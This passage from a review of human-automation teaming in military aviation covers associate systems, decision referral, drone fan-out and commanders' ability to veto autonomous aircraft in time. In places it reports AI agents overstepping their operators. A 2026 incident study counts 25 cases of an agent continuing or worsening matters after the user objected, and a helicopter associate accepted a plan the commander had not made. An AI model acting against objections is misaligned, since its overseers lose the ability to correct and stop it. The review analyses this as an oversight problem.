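Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision themselves. They were a little worse at reporting what the displays currently showed, perhaps because they looked away to consider a suggestion. Part of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, since one asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who had pressed the switch could easily answer that. Taking the decision away from the pilots did not significantly reduce their workload, although that was the reason for doing it.

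Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend leaving it off in demanding phases of flight, but their averages give little support for this. Multitasking efficiency was higher with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64), and the pilots' own workload ratings hardly changed. Pilots' understanding was lower with the panel, but they were better at predicting what would happen next. These results do not justify dropping explanations from a cockpit.

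Pilots also seem more likely to keep using help they have chosen. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators in a similar simulation. Continued use was more strongly linked to switching on the automation unprompted (coefficient of 0.309) than to following a prompt (0.193). However, pilots were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high, so a prompt can reach people who are too busy to think of asking for help.

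The same study found that using the automation 10 per cent more was associated with a gain of about one point in task score, but with no reduction in the workload pilots reported. They may have used the freed attention for their other tasks. An adaptive system that takes over work until the pilot feels less busy could therefore keep doing so after it has already helped.

### How an associate system chooses its response

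The most developed adaptive design for missions like the helicopter example comes from Munich. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe an associate system that acts as a third crew member in a transport helicopter. It is a worker agent, so it has the mission objective. Its basic rule is to leave the crew alone for as long as possible. It decides whether and how to intervene in six steps:

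1. **Refine the plan.** A stored model lists every task the crew might do, how long each takes and how far the software can automate it. The associate uses this model to break a mission step, such as entering the landing area, into small tasks.
2. **Infer the activity.** It works out what each pilot is doing from control inputs, speech and gaze. A commander who looks at the map and enters a new route is probably planning.
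3. **Estimate the demand.** Each task has eight stored values for the demands it makes on seeing, hearing, thinking and responding. The associate combines the values of all current tasks and allows for conflicts between them. Flying by eye while searching a map, for example, is harder than flying by eye while listening to the radio.
4. **Project the demand.** It puts the remaining tasks on a timeline and calculates the demand at each moment. Any period above a threshold counts as a future workload peak.
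5. **Find a reason to act.** This can be a predicted peak, a planned task that nobody has done in time, or a sudden event such as a system failure.
6. **Choose the mildest response that should be enough.**

Suppose nobody has assigned an aircraft to check the landing site. The response depends on what the commander is doing at that moment.

| The crew's situation | Response | At the landing site |
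|---|---|---|
| Already working on the problem | Stay silent | The commander is entering the order, so nothing appears |
| Not working on it, but has capacity to spare | Direct attention | A message appears and the site lights up on the map |
| Not enough capacity | Simplify the task | The software prepares the order, and one button sends it |
| Not enough capacity, and the risk is high | Take over the task | The software sends an aircraft and announces that it has done so |

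The software estimates whether the crew could manage the missing task on top of their current activity, and uses that estimate to choose between directing their attention and simplifying. A general measure of stress, such as heart rate, could not support this choice because it might show that the commander was overloaded, but not which task to remove or whether the overload came from the radio or the map.

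Brand and Schulte describe a simulator case much like the forgotten landing site. A commander who was busy with one aircraft's reconnaissance had not ordered any aircraft to check the next leg of the helicopter's route. The associate predicted a workload peak and raised the automation level of the planning software, which then proposed the missing task. Because the helicopter was about to reach that leg, the associate also accepted the proposal. The pilot later rated this as very helpful.

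In another case, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached and did not complete the after-take-off checklist, which included switching on the helicopter's electronic protection. The associate estimated that flying the take-off and finding the helicopter's position on the map were competing for the pilot's visual attention, so it completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for both support and timing, but 5 for how clear the strategy was.

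The crews rated 45 interventions in all. They found 87 per cent useful and thought the type of response suited the situation in 93 per cent, but they clearly understood what type it was in only 78 per cent. They judged the timing right in 78 per cent. They thought the associate took away too much work in 11 per cent of cases and gave too little help in 14 per cent.

These are good ratings for such an intrusive system, and Brand and Schulte report that it saved the simulated helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. They did not compare crews with and without the system, because they wanted to explore how it worked in realistic missions. A crew may also be more likely to forget the landing gear if it knows the software will lower it. The ratings cover only interventions, so they cannot be used to measure how often the associate failed to intervene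 when it should have.

### A planner that either side can start

The software that proposed the missing route check is a mixed-initiative planner, in which either the person or the software can start or change a plan. The Munich group built such a planner for helicopter crews who command unmanned aircraft. It had three levels of automation and gave more or less help as the situation required. In tests with German military helicopter pilots, its advantages were clearest when time was short.

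Pilots also have the least time to check a proposal at those moments, so accepting one does not show that it was right. A pilot who has just been given a new objective may accept any plan that looks workable, including one that leaves an aircraft short of fuel 20 minutes later. Researchers could test whether pilots accepted the better plans by having other experts rate the accepted and rejected plans without knowing which had been accepted.

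### When the pilot has too little to do

The Munich group's work on fighters shows why an adaptive system should sometimes give work back to the human. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) sets out a concept for one pilot to manage several unmanned combat aircraft. In the group's simulator experiments, agents on three aircraft divided nearly all the work among themselves and needed very little from the pilot. An assistant in the cockpit explained what the agents were doing.

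The pilots completed every mission, but the constant high automation sometimes left them with too little to do. The explanations improved their situation awareness slightly but produced no significant gain in trust. The pilots asked for the option of assigning particular tasks to particular aircraft, especially in quiet periods. Since no mission failed, the experiments do not show that underload caused harm, but a pilot who has had little to do for half an hour may be slow to understand a sudden problem.

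The group responded with a design in which the pilot gives broader orders as workload increases. A very busy pilot gives one objective to the whole team of aircraft. A moderately busy pilot gives each aircraft its own goal, such as observing an area, and in quiet periods the pilot orders single tasks, such as taking one picture. The software chooses which kind of order to use, but the pilot can override its choice.

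On the helicopter mission, the commander could stay involved during the cruise by choosing which stretches of road deserve a closer look. They would learn the terrain this way before the approach. Approving twenty routine course changes would keep them just as busy but teach them much less, so the type of work returned to the commander matters as well as the amount.

#### Help that pilots did not want

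A later experiment by the group tested how much help fighter pilots wanted. Eight German Air Force pilots flew three missions, each with a different type of assistance when a new air-defence site appeared. The software gave a hint, offered a ready-made order for the pilot to accept, or sent the order itself and let the pilot reverse it.

Hints increased workload when the site threatened the pilot's own jet or an unmanned aircraft. The pilots had already noticed the danger, so they had to dismiss the message as well as deal with the threat. They much preferred the ready-made orders to the hints. They thought automatic orders were more appropriate when their own jet was in danger, although the difference was not statistically significant. They criticised automatic orders in less urgent cases.

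The experiment also included deliberately wrong help. When a site threatened only the planned route, the rules required pilots to fly around it, but the software proposed or ordered an attack. Correcting this raised workload only slightly, and pilots rated the mistaken automatic orders surprisingly well, perhaps because a single button reversed them. An easy undo therefore makes a wrong intervention less harmful, provided that the pilot catches it before an aircraft carries out the order. Unwanted help was also Dudek's reason for leaving the initiative with the pilot.

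### Referring only some decisions to the person

An associate system moves whole tasks, but software can also keep a task and pass only the difficult decisions to a person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) presents a method for choosing which decisions to pass on, given that people make more mistakes as they get busier. Participants classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, but the same method could be used in sorting pictures of a road into "blocked" and "clear".

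For each picture, the software estimates the probability *p* that the road is blocked. It then calculates how much the team can expect to lose if it makes the decision, and how much if the person does. The difference is the referral index:

*R(p, w) = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the person decides with workload w*

The software refers the pictures with the highest index to the person. Each extra picture makes the person less accurate on all of them, so the software repeats the calculation for each possible number of referrals and picks the number with the lowest total penalty.

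In the experiment, the penalty was 8 points for a false alarm and 12 for a miss. A person who followed the instructions correctly would detect 87 per cent of the hostile objects and raise a false alarm for 4.6 per cent of the others. Each decision took about 12 seconds, so a person with 15 decisions to make in two minutes could make only 10 properly. If the person guesses the other five, the detection rate falls to about 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises to about 20 per cent. For two road pictures, these rates give the following expected penalties.

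| Probability that the road is blocked | Machine decides | Person decides, lightly loaded | Person decides, 15 pictures in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The software should refer the uncertain picture to the commander even when the commander is busy, but it should refer the nearly certain one only when the commander has time to spare. The calculation assumes that, for any given true answer, the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Thick dust might mislead both, and a referral would then help less than the table indicates.

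Kaza and colleagues measured how accuracy fell with workload in 18 people, then tested a new method on 14 others. In each round of 30 objects, the comparison policy always referred seven at random to the person, while the new method chose which to refer and usually referred no more than nine. The new method had significantly lower penalties (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

Most of the benefit over random choice may have little to do with adjusting the workload. In computer simulations, Kaza and colleagues also tried a policy that always referred the same number of tasks, chosen by their index. It did almost as well as the full method, while random choice did at least 15 per cent worse. They point out that a varying workload can itself cause stress and fatigue. A designer could therefore start with a steady number of well-chosen referrals and vary it only if the mission's demands change a lot.

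Software can also move work from one person to another. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a local and a remote operator solved Sudoku puzzles and stepped in when robots failed. Assigning the failures adaptively rather than at random cut the average time to finish the robots' work from 633 to 572 seconds, and the difference between the two operators' recovery times from 132 to 34 seconds. The operators solved puzzles at the same rate under both methods. Random allocation is again a weak baseline, since even a crew without software would try to give the next problem to whoever was free.

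A helicopter's commander and pilot could share work in this way, although the pilot can take on little extra work during a landing. In *Concept of a Cognitive Agent Supporting Collaboration in Human Teams*, Sachsenhauser and Schulte (2023) proposed extending the associate system to pilots in several aircraft. The extended system would keep a shared record of what each pilot was doing, which tasks were waiting and how much mental capacity each pilot had left. They were still building a laboratory prototype.

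### When the software moves the wrong work

All adaptive systems depend on an estimate of workload, and the estimate may be wrong. Brand and Schulte's associate uses stored values for each task, but a task that a veteran does without thinking may exhaust a new commander. Gaze can also mislead, because a commander looking at the map may be worrying about the weather. If the estimate is too high, the software takes work from a commander who was coping, and if it is too low, the software offers no help to one who is struggling.

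Measuring the body directly does not yet solve this. Vogl and colleagues say real-time physiological signals are noisy and vary between people, so they used a task model instead. The model's estimates were slightly higher when pilots decided for themselves than when the software took over, but the pilots' own ratings during the task were slightly lower. Both differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to trust the model as a measure of how busy a pilot feels.

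A task can pass back and forth between the commander and the software even when the workload estimate is correct. Suppose the software takes a task when the commander's workload rises above 60 and returns one when it falls below 40. The commander's workload is 62, and monitoring the second aircraft accounts for 25 of that. When the software takes this task, workload falls to 37, so the software returns it, which raises workload to 62 again. This can happen whenever a single task contributes more than the gap between the two limits. A wider gap or a minimum time between handovers would break the cycle, but the software would then react more slowly to a real change.

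A harder problem arises when the software writes the plan and then checks whether the person follows it. Brand and Schulte's associate treats a planned task as neglected if nobody has done it in time. A reminder is helpful if the commander made the plan. But in the case of the missing route check, one program proposed the new task and another accepted it, so the plan included a decision the commander had not made.

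Suppose the associate has planned a second look at the bridge, but the commander skips it because the medical team has just radioed that the bridge is open. The software has no record of the call, so it sends a reminder, then prepares the order, and may finally send the aircraft. A busy commander may find it easier to follow the machine's plan than to contest it, and will then be only nominally in command. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, makes this more likely.

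Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in the division of work in advance so the commander can object. The software could also mark which parts of the plan the commander has approved, and ask whether the plan has changed before treating a skipped task as forgotten. The commander needs time to answer, so asking makes sense for a skipped second look at a bridge, but not for landing gear that is still up seconds before touchdown.

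## How many vehicles one commander can handle

Each extra aircraft brings more questions, and every question takes some of the commander's time. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can command at once without losing performance. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and others at Brigham Young University worked out how to estimate it from two lengths of time.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If one robot takes a fifth of it, five robots take all of it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*,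 express the same idea as:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one commander can handle, equals the time a vehicle can work unattended divided by the time it then needs from the commander, plus one. The division gives the number of other vehicles the commander can attend to while the first runs alone, and the "plus one" is that first vehicle. Suppose each reconnaissance aircraft can work unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the commander's attention. The commander can attend to four others in those 120 seconds, so the fan-out is five.

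The "plus one" is correct only if the vehicle keeps working while the commander attends to it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, compare a car, which keeps moving while its driver steers, with a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up. They therefore divide the total time a robot is usefully active by the interaction time. If a reconnaissance aircraft circles uselessly while the commander decides its next task, only its 120 seconds of unattended work count, and the fan-out is four.

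The number of vehicles one commander can handle also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. An aircraft above a layer of cloud can fly safely for an hour without attention, but if its job is to photograph every stretch of road, it starts failing within seconds because the cloud blocks its view. A claim that one person can command eight aircraft means little unless we know the standard the aircraft must meet.

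### Waiting for the commander

A commander aboard a helicopter also helps with the flying and answers the radio, and so can't give the unmanned aircraft undivided attention. If those tasks double the time each interaction takes, from 30 seconds to 60, the fan-out (the number of vehicles one commander can handle) falls from five to three.

An aircraft may also have to wait before the interaction even starts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this delay to the formula:

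*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

An aircraft's waiting time is the sum of two delays. It waits in a queue while the commander is busy with another aircraft, and it loses time when the commander has not noticed that it needs help.

| The commander's situation | Unattended | Interaction | Waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no other work | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5 |
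| Also helps with flying and radio | 120 s | 60 s | 0 s | 3 |
| The same, and aircraft have to wait | 120 s | 60 s | 30 s | 2.3, so 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft. In each half-hour session, 7 or 13 unexpected events forced them to change the plan. Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and failure to notice a problem caused 264 seconds. When there were many changes, including all the waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could handle by 36 to 67 per cent. The cut was smallest with software that acted unless the person objected within 30 seconds, so even that much automation did not remove the problem.

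One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention.

The exact percentages are not very reliable because only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The software also counted people as unaware whenever an aircraft needed help and they did nothing, even if they were thinking about the problem. But the size of the gap between the two delays suggests that quicker menus and buttons will not help much if the commander hasn't noticed that the second aircraft is circling.

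### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average times, so it does not account for the delays when several aircraft need help at once, as they often do. For the commander with no other work, these delays can be estimated with a standard queueing calculation, assuming that actual times vary at random around the averages of 120 and 30 seconds. With five aircraft, one that needs help will find the commander busy with another 69 per cent of the time and will wait 37 seconds on average. With three aircraft, the figures are 38 per cent and 14 seconds.

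The waiting time therefore depends on the number of aircraft, which is what the formula is meant to predict, so a designer has to try each number in turn. With three aircraft, the wait is 14 seconds and the fan-out is 3.7, so three are manageable. With four, the wait is 24 seconds and the fan-out is 3.2, so four are too many. Queues alone reduce the limit from five aircraft to three, even for a commander who notices every problem immediately.

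A commander handling as many vehicles as the basic formula allows is also busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Limiting the commander's busy time to 70 per cent reduces a maximum of five aircraft to three and a half.

Average times can be badly misleading when vehicles have unequal tasks. Crandall and colleagues offer a separate test for mixed teams: each vehicle must be able to run alone while the commander deals with all the others. Suppose two aircraft follow roads, and each can run alone for 240 seconds between 30-second interactions. A third watches the landing site, where people are moving about, and can run alone for only 40 seconds between 45-second interactions. The commander needs 60 seconds to deal with the first two, so this team fails with three aircraft,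 even though putting the averages into the formula gives a fan-out of nearly six.

The fan-out formula also leaves out errors. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it assumes an operator who switches smoothly between robots and has no false alarms. An aircraft that keeps reporting shadows as trucks takes up the commander's attention without getting any work done. A wrong order can take even more, because the commander has to discover the mistake and then send the aircraft back.

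The fan-out formula can make haste look like an improvement. If the commander spends 10 seconds on each interaction instead of 30, the fan-out rises from 5 to 13. The gain is real if a better display has made the problem easier to understand, but the formula gives the same result if the commander has stopped reading. Someone deciding whether a clearing is safe for a helicopter full of medical staff may need two minutes, and they should not be rushed to meet a staffing target.

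### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Recent experiments measure how well people understand the situation as well as how fast they work. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed the drones above a three-dimensional model of the city. They could leave a drone to fly itself, change its route or steer it by hand. Each mission lasted seven minutes, and the simulation froze three times so the pilots could answer questions about it from memory.

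| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Going from five drones to ten nearly doubled the work done, but the pilots became much worse at saying which drones had stopped and why. Fifteen drones would be the best choice for inspecting as many points as possible, but five would be better if the pilot needs to know which drones are in trouble. The pilots' views differed, although most of the professionals thought five was realistic for real flights. One called ten "pushing it" and said of fifteen, "I only do in a simulator".

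With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the plan, for instance by sending a drone to finish a small building first. With 15, they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms.

Before the main study, Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from trial runs in which each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. They treat this as an upper limit and regard five to ten as the practical range. Applying the 70 per cent rule to 10.6 gives about seven, which is within that range. Six pilots are too few to determine the number precisely. A helicopter commander should expect to handle fewer drones, because these pilots had no aircraft of their own to look after and no unreliable radio link.

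The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as when a commander takes over aircraft from a colleague. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse after an increase and slightly better after a decrease than when the number stayed the same.

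After a small reduction in the number of drones, however, viewers tended to find the next clip at least as hard as one with the same number of drones and no change before it, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger group. Hunt and colleagues sensibly suggest adding drones gradually and removing them in larger groups, although the viewers were members of the public who gave no orders, and software could easily report a missing drone. Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment is closer to the decisions a commander makes, and people in it also became less accurate as they got busier.

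### An agent that suggests what to do next

If a commander's attention is the limit, software might help by directing it to the right problem. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an agent to advise a person using six simulated drones to search for missing people. The drones searched autonomously, but the person had to confirm each suspected sighting, deal with faults and adjust settings such as height and speed.

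The agent learned from recordings of earlier operators. Software made many variations of each recording by changing one of the operator's actions and simulating what would have followed. A model trained on about 1,000 of these simulated missions estimated which action was likely to help most. During a search, the agent displayed up to three suggestions, which the operator could ignore.

Forty people took part. One group supplied the recordings, and the other flew missions with and without the agent. They found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26.2 per cent more of the area with the agent. Their workload scores hardly differed (57.5 out of 100 with the agent and 58.9 without). Much of the benefit may have come from actions that people otherwise forget, since they adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it.

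Participants thought they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it, but nobody tested them with seven or eight. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced operators worked well with two drones but struggled with three in complex settings. The main results also measure targets found and ground covered, not whether people confirmed more false sightings. The agent clearly helped people do more with six drones, which supports installing it more strongly than it supports assigning each person two more drones.

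### Three to eight aircraft per fighter

Proposals for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have ranged from three to eight unmanned aircraft for each crewed fighter, according to Trevithick. Under the formula, if each interaction takes a minute and no aircraft ever waits, each of three aircraft must be able to work alone for two minutes, and each of eight for seven minutes. The pilot with eight would still have to deal with one of them every minute.

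Incoming information adds to a pilot's workload even when no aircraft needs a response. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey warned that pilots risked "drowning" in data. He said that pilots flying with the new aircraft should face "a relatively simple set of decisions", and compared the solution to a mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. He also wants to find mistakes in simulation before risking people in the air.

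Losey (2022) recounts in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* that the former F-16 pilot Heather Penney argued four years earlier that the Air Force had to make sure directing drone wingmen would not overwhelm pilots. The Air Force has since ordered the aircraft, but the question remains open.

A simple display helps only if it leaves out the right things. A commander can read "route clear" more easily than sixty photographs, but will also find it harder to question. The drone experiments give some support to the lower end of the proposed range but rather little to eight aircraft, because a fighter pilot has a much harder job to do at the same time than the participants did. The case for eight depends on the aircraft needing very little from the pilot or taking orders as a group.

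### What "one commander" meant in CODE and OFFSET

Two programmes run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to keep the number of operators needed from rising with the number of vehicles. In one of them, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a single mission commander supervised several aircraft that cooperated with one another as a team.

OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) used much larger groups of small drones and ground robots at army training sites built to resemble towns. Its largest swarms had 250 vehicles, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Helping operators track bigger swarms*. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated a swarm commander's workload during the final exercise. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.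 Adams explains in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted only a few minutes.

Nobody could command 100 robots one at a time, because with 30-second interactions, each robot would have to run unattended for almost 50 minutes while the commander dealt with the other 99. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes how the commander instead selected a "play", much as in Miller and Parasuraman's playbook, and made small adjustments to it. The commander's workload probably depends more on the number of plays in progress than on the number of robots.

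The commander may also have had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not "directly command the swarm". Some of the field roles existed because of short battery life and the safety rules for large tests, so a mature system might need fewer people. Still, a ratio of 100 robots to one commander leaves out the other staff, so it is a poor measure of how many people an army would save.

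OFFSET showed that one person can direct a very large group of robots through a demanding mission, even while overloaded. But that doesn't show that an overloaded commander can make every decision well. A few minutes of overload may do no harm while the robots are mapping a street, but may do a great deal of harm if one of them has just reported people at the landing site.

### More autonomy and less judgement

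A more capable onboard agent raises fan-out by lengthening the neglect time. For example, an agent that can find its own way around cloud needs no help from the commander to do so. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a long neglect time is not a merit in itself, since a slow robot can have one merely because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. Autonomy can also lengthen the interaction, for example if the robot needs elaborate instructions before it can work alone.

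People may not use all the independence that a robot offers. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. The figures were far too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. A service that bases its staffing on an agent's abilities will probably overestimate how much independence commanders will give the agent.

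When autonomy lets one commander handle more vehicles, it does so by moving decisions away from the commander. Suppose each reconnaissance aircraft encounters ten decisions an hour that each deserve a minute of human thought, and the commander has 30 minutes of each hour for them. With three aircraft, there are 30 decisions an hour, and the commander has just enough time for them. With eight, there are 80, so the commander can give each about 22 seconds, or give 30 of them a full minute and leave the other 50 to the agents.

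Giving full attention to fewer choices is better if the agents refer the right ones to the commander. They will miss some, because an agent that confidently mistakes smoke for cloud will not refer the decision. The commander will also know less about each aircraft when a question arrives. Cummings and Mitchell call the time needed to get back into a problem "cognitive reorientation", though they could not measure it separately. If better agents double the neglect time from 120 to 240 seconds but each interaction takes the commander 80 seconds instead of 60, the fan-out rises from three to four. It would rise to five if each interaction still took 60 seconds.

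A planner could therefore start with the decisions that need a person's full attention, and estimate how often they arise and how long they take when the commander isn't rushed. Judging the landing site on the medical flight is one such decision. If it takes two minutes, all the other aircraft, however many there are, must be able to operate safely for two minutes without the commander.

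## Whether the commander can notice, correct and stop an error

A commander who needs two minutes to judge a landing site controls that decision only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Controllability is the commander's practical ability to notice, understand, correct and stop what the vehicle does, in time. An order-checking agent may catch a mistake before the aircraft sets off. Once the vehicle is acting, a correction takes up time in five ways:

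1. noticing that something needs attention;
2. understanding what the vehicle is doing and what is wrong with it;
3. deciding what it should do instead;
4. transmitting the correction;
5. the vehicle's response, from receiving the correction to changing what it does.

The correction works only if these times add up to less than the time available:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting + response < time left before the irreversible act*

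The time available to correct an error starts when the error first becomes visible, which may be long before the commander looks at the screen, and ends when the error becomes irreversible. That point depends on the mission. For example, once an aircraft has left the landing site with too little fuel to come back, nobody can reverse the decision.

Errors in the last two steps are easy to overlook because designers tend to assume that a stop command will work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 classification of failures by AI agents that act for users, covers 695 incidents. In 60 of them, nobody intervened in time. In 42, somebody recognised the problem but failed to regain control, and in 25 of those 42 the agent carried on or made matters worse even though the user had objected. The proportions would be different for aircraft, but the 42 cases are a good reason to test the stop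 command as thoroughly as the autopilot.

### Twenty seconds of work in a 15-second window

Suppose the third aircraft is watching the landing site and its agent proposes to fly home to protect its fuel reserve. The route home passes behind a ridge that cuts the data link, so the commander cannot call the aircraft back once it is there. The software works at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the aircraft will leave in 15 seconds unless the commander objects. The commander is on the radio when the message appears. The times below are invented but not unusual.

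| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 6 s | 6 s |
| Understand it | 7 s | 13 s |
| Decide to refuse | 4 s | 17 s |
| Transmit the veto | 1 s | 18 s |
| The agent cancels the departure | 2 s | 20 s |

The commander is still deciding when the veto window closes. A faster data link could save one second at most. With a tone in the headset, the commander might notice the message in two seconds instead of six, but the veto would still come too late, after 16 seconds. If the message also gave the reason and the fuel figures, understanding it might take four seconds instead of seven, and the veto would take effect after 13 seconds.

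If all three aircraft send such a request at once, the commander notices the three messages together, then needs 11 seconds to understand and decide each one. The vetoes take effect after 20, 31 and 42 seconds, but all three windows close after 15 seconds. Extending the windows to 25 seconds would allow only the first veto to take effect in time. A fan-out figure based on average times does not account for requests that arrive together.

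Pressing the commander to hurry is a poor solution. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information they had. If an act is irreversible, it would be better for the aircraft to hold its position until the commander approves than to treat silence as approval. The agent then has to ask while there is still enough fuel to wait.

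A commander may respond promptly and still be unable to prevent a crash if the agent hands over control too late. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), a sound signalled that a person had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the person had up to seven seconds to pick one of the available actions or reject them all. In the last trial, every action led to a crash. The researchers designed it this way so that everyone would experience a bad outcome, but real systems can hand over just as late, for example when an aircraft can no longer clear a hill.

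### Why people notice late

People who take over a task from a machine they have been supervising are often slower or less accurate than people who have been doing the task by hand. Researchers call this out-of-the-loop performance loss and usually explain it by weaker situation awareness. The loss is worse when people check the machine too little because it has worked well so far (complacency) or readily accept its advice without looking at the evidence (automation bias).

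*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. For example, a commander might leave the pictures of the landing site unopened because no warning appeared. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to use the valley road when the picture beside it shows water.

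Both are more likely with reliable machines. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. A better agent is still preferable because it gives less wrong advice, but the commander is less prepared for the mistakes it does make.

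#### The lumberjack effect

The best-known summary of this research is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better as long as it worked and worse when it failed. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

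The average rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51. The average was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload also tended to fall as automation increased, but the results varied a lot between experiments.

The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments comparing software that only analyses a situation with software that also selects the action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that a commander should keep some role in choosing actions, even when the agent does all the analysis. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. Another limitation is that most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

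Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. They found no support for it, and one measure of situation awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation itself. A valve in the simulated plant had stuck, but the software guiding the operators kept working and might well have helped them deal with it. They also objected that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance.

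The objection about the valve is convincing. It also matters on the helicopter mission, where an agent may help greatly with a failing engine but not when it has itself mistaken smoke for cloud. But the reply does not show that the effect occurs among professionals in complex work, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found part of the effect in an experiment where 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. Each version missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

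Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they resolved about as many. On the helicopter mission, a 12-second delay would use up most of a 15-second veto window. However, students with the less automated version raised more false alarms.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how busy they felt on a ten-point scale. When a student's answer was one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. The problem here was being busy, rather than the boredom that designers often worry about. The approach to the landing site may therefore be the worst time for an agent to make a mistake, even though a helicopter commander is alert then.

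#### Whether training helps

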